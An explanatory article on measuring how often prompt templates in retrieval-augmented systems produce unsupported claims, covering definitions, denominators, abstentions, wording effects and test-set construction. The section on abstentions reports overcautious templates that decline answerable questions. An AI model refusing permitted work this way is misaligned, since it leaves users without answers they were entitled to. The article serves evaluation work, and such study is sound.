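# Measuring how often a prompt produces unsupported claims before it is deployed

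## What a prompt's hallucination rate measures

Many companies and public bodies now answer questions with a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. The software around the model usually inserts each question into a prompt template, which has fixed instructions and layout, a slot for the question, and often another slot for documents that should contain the answer. The model's answers sometimes include statements that the documents don't support. Engineers call these statements hallucinations, and a prompt's hallucination rate is an estimate of how often they occur.

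Teams estimate a prompt's hallucination rate before release because a user who sees only the answer is unlikely to spot an unsupported claim, and because a team choosing between two wordings of a template needs a number to compare them by. Researchers and vendors use "hallucination rate" for several different fractions, so the same set of answers can yield 3% under one definition and 31% under another.

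### From template to answer

Suppose a template instructs the model to answer only from the documents below, and to say so if they do not cover the question. When a user sends a question, a retrieval system searches a collection of documents already split into passages and ranks the passages by how well they match the question. Software copies the top few passages into the template, adds the question, and sends the result as one text to the model, which generates an answer. This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model draws each word or part of a word in the answer from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model takes the most likely continuation.

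Every part of the system can change the number of unsupported claims. If the search misses the paragraph that holds the answer, the model can only decline to answer or rely on what it learned in training, however good the instructions are. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. It compared eight systems, built from two retrieval methods and four models, on 149 English questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. All eight used the same default template, a temperature of zero and the ten best passages of 600 tokens (word pieces) each, according to *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026).

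With GPT-5 as the model and BM25 as the retriever, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, 20.1% of the GDPR answers had at least one unsupported claim. With the same prompt template but E5 as the retriever, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning, 36.2% did. The rate also varied with the documents. When GPT-5 and BM25 were used on the civil code, only 8.3% of answers had unsupported claims.

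A hallucination rate applies to a whole configuration, which consists of the prompt template, model version, sampling settings, retrieval system and document collection. Changing the model version creates a new configuration that needs a new measurement, even if the template stays the same. Anyone who publishes a rate should therefore publish the settings too. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, is a fair example because it lists its prompts, temperatures and output limits.

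### What counts as an unsupported claim

A claim is one checkable statement, and a sentence may contain several. The source is the text the answer should be based on, usually the documents supplied with the question. A claim is unsupported if the source contradicts it or does not contain it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, call contradicted content "intrinsic" hallucination and content that cannot be verified from the source "extrinsic" hallucination.

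Whether the supplied source supports a claim (faithfulness) is separate from whether the claim is true (factuality). In an invented example, a library's help page reads: "Members may keep a book for three weeks and renew it once. Late returns cost 20 pence a day." A member asks how long a loan lasts and what happens if the book is late. The model answers: "You can keep a book for three weeks and renew it twice. Late returns cost 20 pence a day, up to a maximum of £5." The library raised the charge to 30 pence last month but forgot to update the page. The £5 limit is real but appears only on a notice at the desk.

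| Claim in the answer | Against the source | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| A loan lasts three weeks | Supported | True |
| Members may renew twice | Unsupported (contradicted) | False |
| Late returns cost 20 pence a day | Supported | False |
| The charge stops at £5 | Unsupported (absent) | True |

Two of the four claims are unsupported and two are false, but they are not the same two. A faithfulness test passes the outdated charge because the error is in the library's page, and rewording the template would not fix it. The test fails the £5 limit even though a member could rely on it. That strictness suits a service whose owner has to trace every statement to a document, but is less suitable for a general assistant.

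The rate also depends on whether evaluators count individual claims or whole sentences. Chen and colleagues had people label each sentence as "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" or "Supplementary", and treated "Supplementary" sentences as faithful. If one unsupported claim is enough to fail a sentence, both sentences of the library answer fail, and the rate rises from 50% to 100%.

Real answers are harder to label than the library's, because models paraphrase and combine. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Das et al., 2026), a benchmark of questions on Canadian case law, found that at least 20% of claims lacked support in the documents under every set-up. The researchers then read 25 of the unsupported claims from the model that did best when the system had to find its own documents. About 60% were loose syntheses, which had some basis in the texts but strayed too far from their meaning to count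 as supported. The other 40% were hallucinations. From this the researchers estimated a hallucination rate between 8% and 29%. Twenty-five claims is a small sample, but it shows that graders need a rule for loose synthesis before they start. Graders also need to check whether cited sources support the claims. An earlier study of commercial legal research tools, cited in the benchmark paper, found that the most common failure was a real legal source that did not support the statement attached to it.

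Labeling by hand is slow, so teams often add a judge, which is a model or model-based program that labels claims or answers as supported or unsupported. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsupported answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of truly supported answers that it passes. If 8 of 80 answers are unsupported and the judge flags 6 of them, its sensitivity is 75%. If it also flags 6 of the 72 supported answers, its specificity is 92%, and it counts 12 unsupported answers instead of 8.

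Chance adds a further error, since another 80 questions would have given a somewhat different count. A confidence interval indicates the likely size of this error. It is a range computed by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 8 bad answers in 80, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to about 19%.

### The denominator decides the figure

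For example, a model might decline 20 of 100 test questions and answer the other 80. The 80 answers contain 400 claims, and graders find 8 of them unsupported. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are unsupported, here 2%. The answer-level rate is the share of the 80 answers that contain at least one unsupported claim, which depends on how the 8 claims are distributed among the answers.

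| Fraction | If the 8 claims fall in 8 answers | If they fall in 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims / 400 claims | 2% | 2% |
| Affected answers / 80 answers | 10% | 2.5% |
| Affected answers / 100 questions | 8% | 2% |

An editor who plans to check every line would want the claim-level rate, which gives a rough idea of how many corrections to expect. The answer-level rate is more relevant to a user who acts on one answer at a time.

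A simple formula connects the two rates if one is willing to assume that claims fail independently. Let each claim have probability *p* of being unsupported. It is then supported with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* claims in an answer are supported with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 5, this gives 9.6%, close to the 10% in the table. With 20 claims per answer, it gives 33%, so longer answers can more than triple the answer-level rate even when each claim is just as reliable.

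Claims in the same answer are not independent, because they share causes of error. One irrelevant passage can make every claim the model draws from it unsupported. If a question contains a false assumption, the model may accept it and base several further claims on it. Unsupported claims therefore tend to cluster in the same answers, so fewer answers are affected than the formula predicts.

In the legal study, for example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, averaged 6.1 claims per answer on the French civil code when paired with BM25. Das and colleagues put its claim-level hallucination rate at 17.9%. If unsupported claims occurred independently of one another, somewhere between 60% and 70% of its answers would have contained at least one, depending on how one averages over answers of different lengths. In fact, 45.8% did, and 44 of those 77 answers contained two or more.

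Unsupported claims were hardly bunched when GPT-4 with BM25 answered the GDPR questions. Only 2.9% of its claims were unsupported, but 30.9% of its answers (46 of 149) contained at least one. This is close to the formula's prediction of about 33% for answers averaging 13.5 claims. Of the 46 affected answers, 32 had one unsupported claim, 11 had two and 3 had three. It would be accurate to call this system 97% reliable, even though nearly a third of its answers contain something unsupported.

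Comparisons between systems have the same problem. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 and the older open model Mixtral-8x7B, both with BM25, had the same answer-level rate, 20.1%. But GPT-5 wrote 17.9 claims per answer and had a claim-level rate of 1.5%, while Mixtral wrote 10.1 and had a rate of 3.4%. GPT-5 therefore hallucinated less than Mixtral when measured by claim, but not when measured by answer. A template that asks for fuller answers can cause the same discrepancy within a single model.

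The 2.9% for GPT-4 also depends on a lenient definition, which counts a claim as hallucinated only if neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer supports it. Das and colleagues also report that 7.6% of the same claims lack support when compared with the passages alone. The claims that make up the difference, 4.7% of the total, match the reference answer but not the retrieved text, so the model presumably supplied them from its training. The right figure for a test of faithfulness to the passages is 7.6%.

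Their separate "strict" rates, which count only contradicted claims, are less reliable. An automatic checker assigned the labels, and it recognised contradictions poorly when the researchers compared its labels with a legal expert's. In several rows the strict answer-level rate is higher than the ordinary one, which could not happen if contradicted claims were a subset of the unsupported ones.

Artificial Analysis uses the words "hallucination rate" for something else again. Its AA-Omniscience test asks short factual questions and supplies no documents or tools, so it measures factuality. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a grading model that sorts each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. They then define the hallucination rate as

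incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps this definition. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the company reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's rate means that, of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the rest, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

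According to its published scores, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its "hallucination rate" is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

A model can make fewer errors than another and still score worse on this measure. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4 has a rate of 60%, while one that gets 50 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 40%. Artificial Analysis designed the measure to show how readily a model guesses when it does not know the answer, and it is reasonable for that purpose. It is of little use for predicting how often answers written from supplied documents will contain unsupported claims.

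### Abstentions belong beside the rate

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer or states that the source does not contain the answer. A template that made the model decline every question would produce no unsupported claims, so no template that answered questions could appear to do better. Its rate per question would be zero, and its rate per attempted answer would be undefined, because there would be no answers to divide by.

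Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their net score. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, because most models at the time scored below zero. The real model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

In practice, the more likely danger is a template that is merely overcautious. Suppose a stricter wording raises the abstentions in the batch of 100 from 20 to 50 and cuts the affected answers from 8 to 2. The answer-level rate drops from 10% to 4%, but the number of clean answers also drops, from 72 to 48. The team has lost 24 good answers to avoid 6 bad ones. The rate alone doesn't show whether that trade is worthwhile, because it may be acceptable for questions about drug doses but not for questions about library fines.

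Declining is the right answer when the source does not cover the question, but declining a question it does cover is a different kind of failure from making an unsupported claim. The test set therefore needs both kinds of question, with abstentions counted separately for each. The team also needs a rule for replies that answer part of a question and decline the rest. One workable rule is to treat such a reply as an attempt and grade its claims.

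OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise separates accurate responses, errors and abstentions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions and o4-mini to 1%. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 22% and 24%, but their error rates were 26% and 75%, so comparing accuracy alone would hide most of the difference between them. OpenAI objects that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, which favours models that guess.

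Accuracy is still worth reading alongside the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and added that accuracy had not suffered, "unlike some models". Without that remark, a reader could not have ruled out that the newer model answered fewer questions correctly and declined more.

A fair report on the batch of 100 questions would give the counts: 80 questions answered, 20 declined, 8 of the 400 claims unsupported, and 8 of the 80 answers containing an unsupported claim (assuming each unsupported claim is in a different answer). Readers can calculate any of the fractions from these.

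### The order of a validation

The definitions have to come first, because a team that picks its denominator after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the results look better. A full validation then runs roughly as follows.

1. Write down the configuration, what counts as the source, what counts as a claim, and which rates the team will report.
2. Collect test questions of each kind that users will ask, including some that the source cannot answer. Set part of them aside as a holdout set, which nobody looks at while writing prompts.
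3. Generate answers to the remaining questions with each candidate template, and keep every other part of the configuration the same.
4. Have people label a sample of the answers, with some answers going to more than one person to see how far they agree.
5. Run the judge on the same sample. These doubly labelled answers are the calibration set, and they give estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
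6. Run the judge on the rest of the answers, correct its counts for its known errors, and choose a template on the corrected rates and the abstentions together.
7. Run the chosen template once on the holdout set, and report the corrected rate with its confidence interval and the abstention counts.
8. After release, sample real questions and measure again, since users may ask things that the test set did not contain.

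## How much the wording of a prompt changes the rate

Testing several candidate templates makes sense only if their wording affects the rate. In some experiments, adding one instruction cut the rate by more than half, while in others a similar instruction had no effect. Most of the large effects come from tests of trick questions, so they are a poor guide to the effect on ordinary traffic. Rewording a prompt can also change the answers to half the questions without changing the average rate.

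### A line of caution

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted one false detail in each of 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had checked. The detail was an invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The researchers ran the cases through six models under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs: default settings, a prompt with an added warning, and temperature zero. They counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the planted detail.

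The warning lowered the mean rate across the six models from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, which did best, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly lower the rate. This is unsurprising, because a model that treats an invented test as real will probably do so in its most likely answer too.

These figures measure how often a model accepts a false premise, which is only one source of unsupported claims. An answer that merely repeated the name "serum neurostatin" would be faithful to its source, since the name is in the text the model received. Every case in the experiment also contained a false detail, while most real questions do not. If 2% of a service's questions contained one, and the warning worked as well as it did in the experiment, it would lower the overall rate by about 0.4 percentage points (2% of the 22-point reduction). Because every case contained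 a false detail, the experiment also could not show whether the warning causes models to treat real tests as doubtful.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect held for GPT-5, a newer model. When given otherwise standard clinical cases that each contained one fabricated detail, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a single mitigation prompt, GPT-5's rate dropped to 7.67%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o with a warning. Which model had the lower rate depended on whether the prompt included a warning, so it's risky to pick a model before writing the prompt template.

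### How the request is framed

The wording of a prompt can affect the rate even when it contains no instruction about accuracy. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 270 programming requests that each contained a trap. A typical request named a software package that does not exist, and the model should have pointed that out. The models wrote ungrounded code 54% of the time.

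Dasu and colleagues wrapped each request in one of ten framing templates. Models hallucinated 64% of the time when asked for an example for internal documentation, 44% when the request was a casual question, and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. The gap between the documentation frame and the two question frames was 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). Mentioning a deadline or a request from a tech lead produced rates in between, at 52% and 56%. The researchers think models hallucinate more when a request sounds like work that someone has already approved than when it sounds like an open question. If so, software that turns support tickets into prompts may get more fabrication than a chat window would.

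The interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty in the size of the gap. Each request appeared in only one frame, so the comparison uses 23 requests in the documentation frame and 62 different ones in the two question frames. The documentation frame may have received harder requests by chance, although the frames kept the same order after the researchers subtracted the average rate for each type of request. The comparison is also between the frame with the highest rate of the ten and the two with the lowest, which tends to exaggerate a difference. A team testing its own templates can avoid both problems by putting every question through every template and deciding beforehand which templates to compare.

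In the same study, prompt identity explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and model identity explained 15%. "Prompt" here means one of the 270 requests together with its frame, so the 34% mostly reflects what the user asked for and cannot be attributed to the template. Thirty-three of the requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, while 10 fooled none. In this benchmark, the choice of requests affected the measured rate more than the choice of model did.

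### Equal averages, different answers

Two templates can give the same rate but produce unsupported claims on different questions, so equal rates don't show that the wording made no difference. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested for this on 16 models and eight sets of factual questions. They varied the format of each prompt while trying to keep its meaning the same. For Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, they shuffled the order of the answer options. They took the model's answer to be the option it rated most probable, adjusted for length, so any change of answer came from the format rather than from random sampling.

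They used two measures. Write *G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*ₖ)) for the option that model *G* chooses when question *x*ₖ appears in format *p*ᵢ. Ambiguity over *n* questions is

α = (1/*n*) Σₖ maxᵢ,ⱼ **1**[*G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*ₖ)) ≠ *G*(*p*ⱼ(*x*ₖ))]

The term in brackets equals 1 if two formats lead to different choices and 0 if they lead to the same one. The maximum is therefore 1 as soon as any pair of formats disagrees, and α is the share of questions whose answer changes at least once. Self-consistency applies to a single question:

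SC(*x*ₖ) = 1 − Pr[*G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*ₖ)) ≠ *G*(*p*ⱼ(*x*ₖ))]

Self-consistency (SC) is the chance that two formats drawn at random produce the same answer. For example, if a model chooses option A under eight formats and option B under two, the question counts as ambiguous, and its SC is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 (drawing with replacement). With a nine-to-one split, it would be 0.82. Ganesh and colleagues call a question "prompt-agnostic" if its SC is 0.8 or above and "prompt-sensitive" if it is lower.

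Ambiguity can rise or stay the same as a tester adds formats, but it can't fall, because each new format is another chance for the results to differ. So two ambiguity figures are comparable only if they come from the same number and kind of variations.

These are some of the results on Med-HALT:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across formats | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
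| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 28.5% | 0.6 points | 56.4% |
| Pythia-12B | 28.2% | 0.4 points | 50.1% |

Accuracy barely changed because each model gained roughly as many correct answers as it lost when the format changed, yet three of these four models changed their answers to at least half of the questions. The two Llama models score equally well on accuracy, but one is about twice as likely to change its answer when the options are reordered.

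On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, ambiguity was much lower, roughly 17% to 23% for the largest models in each family. Most of the errors were persistent, meaning the model chose the same wrong answer whatever the format. Asking the model several times can expose an unstable answer, but it won't expose a persistent error, which needs a better source or an outside check.

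Two templates tested on the same 100 questions might each produce 10 answers with unsupported claims. If the same 10 questions fail under both, the wording is probably not the cause, and the team should look at the documents or the model. If each template fails on a different 10, the system is unreliable on 20 questions, and the choice of template determines which 10 it gets wrong. That choice could matter a great deal if one set concerns drug doses and the other opening hours. Because the totals are the same in both cases, the team has to keep a record for each question, with the answer, the template and the retrieved passages. A later section uses these records for paired comparisons to decide whether two prompts differ.

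If the temperature is above zero, some answers will change even when the prompt does not. Running the same template several times shows how much they vary, and only changes larger than that count as an effect of wording.

Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and the model had to pick an option. They avoided free-text answers because those would need a judge, whose errors would mix with the model's. Most of the models, which range from GPT-J to Llama 3, are old by now, and none has more than 30 billion parameters. The tests also measured factuality, so a figure of 50% or 60% shouldn't be expected from a current model that writes answers from supplied documents.

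There is some evidence that the pattern extends to short written answers. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first found questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked those questions again with different prompts. Some added a persona or deliberate typing errors, and others only asked for accuracy. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 3.7% to 13.9% of the answers became wrong. Even the prompts that demanded truthfulness made 4% to 12% of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but it answered Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

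That doesn't mean asking for accuracy does harm overall. Simhi and colleagues started only from correct answers, so a new prompt could introduce errors but not fix any. The original prompt also included three worked examples and the new prompts only one, which may account for some of the change. To see whether the same questions failed under two kinds of prompt, they divided the number that failed under both by the number that failed under either. This overlap was between 0.29 and 0.47 for the same model but only 0.09 to 0.16 between different models, so a list of questions that one model fails is of limited use for testing another.

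### Retrieval and error detectors

Adding retrieved documents improves answers on average, but it can make some of them less consistent across wordings. Ganesh and colleagues paraphrased the questions in two of their benchmarks and added Wikipedia passages found with BM25, a retriever that matches words. The model got more questions consistently right, but many that it had previously got wrong in the same way every time now got varying answers. The researchers traced this to the search. A paraphrase contains different words, so BM25 may return a different passage, and it was much more likely to have done so for the questions with unstable answers. They did not check that their automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the instability may be a reasonable response to a changed question.

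For many systems, this finding applies more to users' wording than to the template's. If the software searches with the user's question alone, a new instruction in the template cannot change which passages it retrieves, unless the template also tells the model to rewrite the question as a search query. A team can separate the template's effect on the search from its effect on the model's answers by running the old and new templates on the same saved passages, then again with live retrieval. A difference that appears only in the live run comes from the search.

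Instability also affects tools designed to detect hallucinations from the model's own uncertainty. Ganesh and colleagues tested four such tools, including SelfCheck, which adapts the idea that a model's repeated answers will disagree when it is making something up. They ran the tests on three benchmarks and compared average detector scores for each of the 16 models. The scores differed significantly between prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, and between correct and incorrect answers in 6 of the 12.

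They conclude that the detectors track consistency, not correctness. Their results are slightly more favorable to the detectors, which separated right from wrong answers half the time, though a significance test on averages doesn't measure how well a detector would sort individual answers. On TruthfulQA, however, none of the four detectors distinguished correct from incorrect answers at the usual 5% level. This is expected when errors are persistent, because a model that repeats the same misconception every time looks certain. A team that used such a detector to compare templates could favor the one with the most consistent mistakes. Later sections cover judges that compare an answer with its source, which work differently.

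### Permission to decline, and instructions to guess

Instructions about abstention have the clearest effects of those that teams commonly try. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compared three OpenAI models with and without an instruction to abstain. The models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of items without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on none and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 6%, but the two GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. With no context provided, the instruction made both GPT-4o models abstain every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained only 62% of the time.

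Telling a model that it could refuse did not work for every model family. *When helpfulness backfires* tested models with requests for false medical information that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. When the prompt said that the model could reject the request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. Llama performed about the same with or without this permission. Llama3-8B did improve when the prompt hinted that it should first recall the relevant facts, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain its failure.

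The opposite instruction can have just as large an effect. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked two models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first plainly and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
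|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The note raised GPT-5-mini's error rate by 56 percentage points and its accuracy by about 6, so only around one in ten of the extra answers was right. It hardly affected o4-mini, which already attempted nearly every question. A template that tells the model to always be helpful and give an answer may have a similar effect, though Kalai and colleagues did not test that wording.

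They also tried stating how much an abstention is worth. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*, a model should answer only when its estimated probability of being right is greater than *t*. The researchers added this rule to the questions for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with *t* set at 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four abstained more as *t* rose. At *t* = 0.5 the rule also improved their net scores (correct minus wrong), from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro, which started at 0.43, gained only 0.03.

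The models still answered too often. At *t* = 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues supplied no documents, so these results concern what the models learned in training. Still, they are some of the better evidence that an instruction can shift the behavior of models from four different companies in the same direction.

### Sources, citations and length

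"Answer only from the documents below" is among the most familiar instructions in retrieval systems, but it seems to have rarely been tested on its own. Templates usually combine it with permission to say that the documents don't contain the answer, and tests of abstention suggest that this permission may account for much of any reduction in unsupported claims. A team can separate the two effects by comparing four templates on the same questions: one with neither sentence, two with one sentence each, and one with both. The results should include abstentions on answerable questions.

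Requiring citations adds another kind of claim that the model can get wrong. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental health conditions without supplying any papers. The model fabricated 35 of its 176 citations. Of the fabricated citations, 33 included a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles, so checking only that the links worked would not have caught them.

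The model fabricated 24% of citations when asked for a specialized review and 17% when asked for a general one, which was not a significant difference. For binge eating disorder, the rates were 46% (11 of 24 citations) and 17% (6 of 36). This was the only one of the three conditions with a significant difference, and the numbers are small, so the result may partly be chance. The study can't settle whether requiring citations makes the rest of an answer more reliable, because it had no reviews without citations for comparison. Its results also may not apply to a system that supplies numbered passages, which gives the model real sources to choose from. A team that requires citations should grade them separately from the claims.

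Asking for shorter answers lowers the answer-level rate even if each claim is as likely to be unsupported as before, because shorter answers contain fewer claims. The model may also make different claims when asked to be brief, for instance by leaving out a qualification that made a statement accurate. Such a change can show up in the claim-level rate, so a comparison of long and short templates needs both rates.

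### Which effects carry over

A warning about false details helped both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and stating the value of an abstention helped models from four companies, so the direction of these effects seems fairly consistent among capable models. Their size varies much more, with a drop of 30 points for GPT-4o and 57 points for GPT-5. An instruction's effect appears to depend on whether the model follows it reliably, which GPT-3.5-turbo did not, and on how much room the model's existing behaviour leaves for change, as with o4-mini's guessing. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* reports that asking for reasoning steps before the answer reduces hallucination in some models but not all.

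Most of the models in these tests of instructions are at least a generation older than those in use in late 2026. A template may have scored best on last year's model because it corrected a tendency that the new model doesn't have, and its warnings may now mainly cause needless refusals. When a team changes the model, it should retest both the template in use and the ones it rejected, including the plain version with no warnings.

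## Building the set of test questions

In the benchmark of trick programming requests, the choice of requests affected the measured rate more than the choice of model did. A team testing its own template can also change the rate by including more or fewer awkward questions. The rate therefore means little unless the team can say where its questions came from and how it chose them.

### Where the questions come from

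Test questions usually come from real users, from experts who write them, from a model that generates them from the documents, or from a file of past failures. The team can estimate the rate of unsupported claims in actual use only from real users' questions, sampled at random so that it knows each question's chance of selection. Suppose a service received 10,000 questions last month and the team draws 400 at random. Each question had a 4% chance of selection, so each sampled question represents 25 of the month's questions, and the share of answers with unsupported claims in the sample estimates the share for the whole month.

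The chances don't have to be equal, as long as the team knows them. Let π*ᵢ* be the chance of selecting question *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if its answer contains an unsupported claim and 0 if not. The estimated rate is

Σ(*yᵢ* / π*ᵢ*) / Σ(1 / π*ᵢ*)

so a question with a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts 50 times as much as one that was certain to be in the sample.

Questions written by experts, generated questions and past failures are for finding faults. Experts know which mistakes would be serious, so they write good tests of drug doses or legal deadlines, but they also know the documents and tend to use their vocabulary. Nobody can calculate π for a question that an expert made up. Generated questions can cover pages that no user has asked about yet. Past failures show whether an old fault has come back, but each one was included because its answer was bad, so the team can't infer anything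 about ordinary traffic from a 20% failure rate on them.

A new service has no user questions to sample. The closest substitutes are search-box logs and help-desk emails, though people may phrase things differently for a chatbot. Cleaning the logs can also make the sample less representative. If 300 of the 10,000 questions ask about opening hours, removing duplicates leaves only one of them. Dropping vague questions may remove the ones the model handles worst.

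Published benchmarks rarely use random samples. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling. It also found that 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. The paper illustrates the danger with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers.

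The US standards agency NIST makes a related distinction in its publication AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report* defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. The wider interval does not correct for using the wrong kind of question. The population includes only questions similar to those in the test, so a test of 500 generated questions supports a conclusion only about generated questions.

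### Generating questions from the documents

Liang, Arun and colleagues (2024), in *THaMES*, describe an early tool that builds a test set from any collection of documents. Their models are out of date, but the steps are still a good guide to how such tools work:

1. Split the documents into passages and index the passages by meaning.
2. Pick a passage at random, along with others that are close to it in meaning.
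3. Ask a model (they used GPT-4o-mini) for a batch of simple questions about the text.
4. Have the model rewrite the questions into harder types, such as questions that need reasoning or several passages.
5. Filter out questions that break set rules, for example those that make no sense without the passage.
6. Have the model write the correct answer from the original passage.
7. Generate wrong answers, score each with two checking models, and keep the one that fits the facts least.

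In step 2, the program selects passage *i* with probability *pᵢ* = *wᵢ* / Σ*wⱼ*. The weight *wᵢ* is 1/(*cᵢ* + 1), where *cᵢ* is presumably the number of times the program has already used the passage. The program is therefore more likely to select passages it has used less often. For example, if there are three passages, used 0, 1 and 3 times, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and their chances of selection are 57%, 29% and 14%.

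Liang and colleagues produced 2,100 items this way. They used the wrong answers from step 7 to test whether models could recognize a hallucination, so a team that only wants to measure a template's rate of unsupported claims can skip that step. One weakness is that the same small model writes both the question and the reference answer, so if it misreads a passage, both will contain the mistake. Liang and colleagues suggest adding some human checking. The method also starts every question from a passage that answers it, so the set contains no questions the documents can't answer.

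Spreading test questions evenly across sources helps find faults, but users ask about some sources much more than others. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students had recently wanted answered, for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' averaged 6.8. A typical student question was "Session end date?" The university's academic calendar was the source for a quarter of the 165 student questions that a single page could answer, while no source accounted for more than 5.5% of the generated questions.

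The difference affected the choice of retrieval system. The right page was among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the system, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. A hybrid of word matching and meaning matching did best on the generated questions, but it had no advantage on the students' questions and took eight times as long as the fastest system. Generating more questions would not have helped. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions, the hybrid scored at least 82% on every subset.

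The popularity of a few pages can also raise a retrieval score. A program that always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, as high as the best real system. Kucia and Gawlik collected the questions in a survey of 89 students and removed duplicates, so even their "authentic" set is not a random sample of traffic. They also measured retrieval rather than unsupported claims.

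van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested whether generated questions rank systems in the same order as human ones. They used four document collections, two of them from the software company Pega, with about 100 human and 100 generated questions for each. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

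Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four systems make six pairs, so if the rankings disagree on the order of one pair, τ falls to (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

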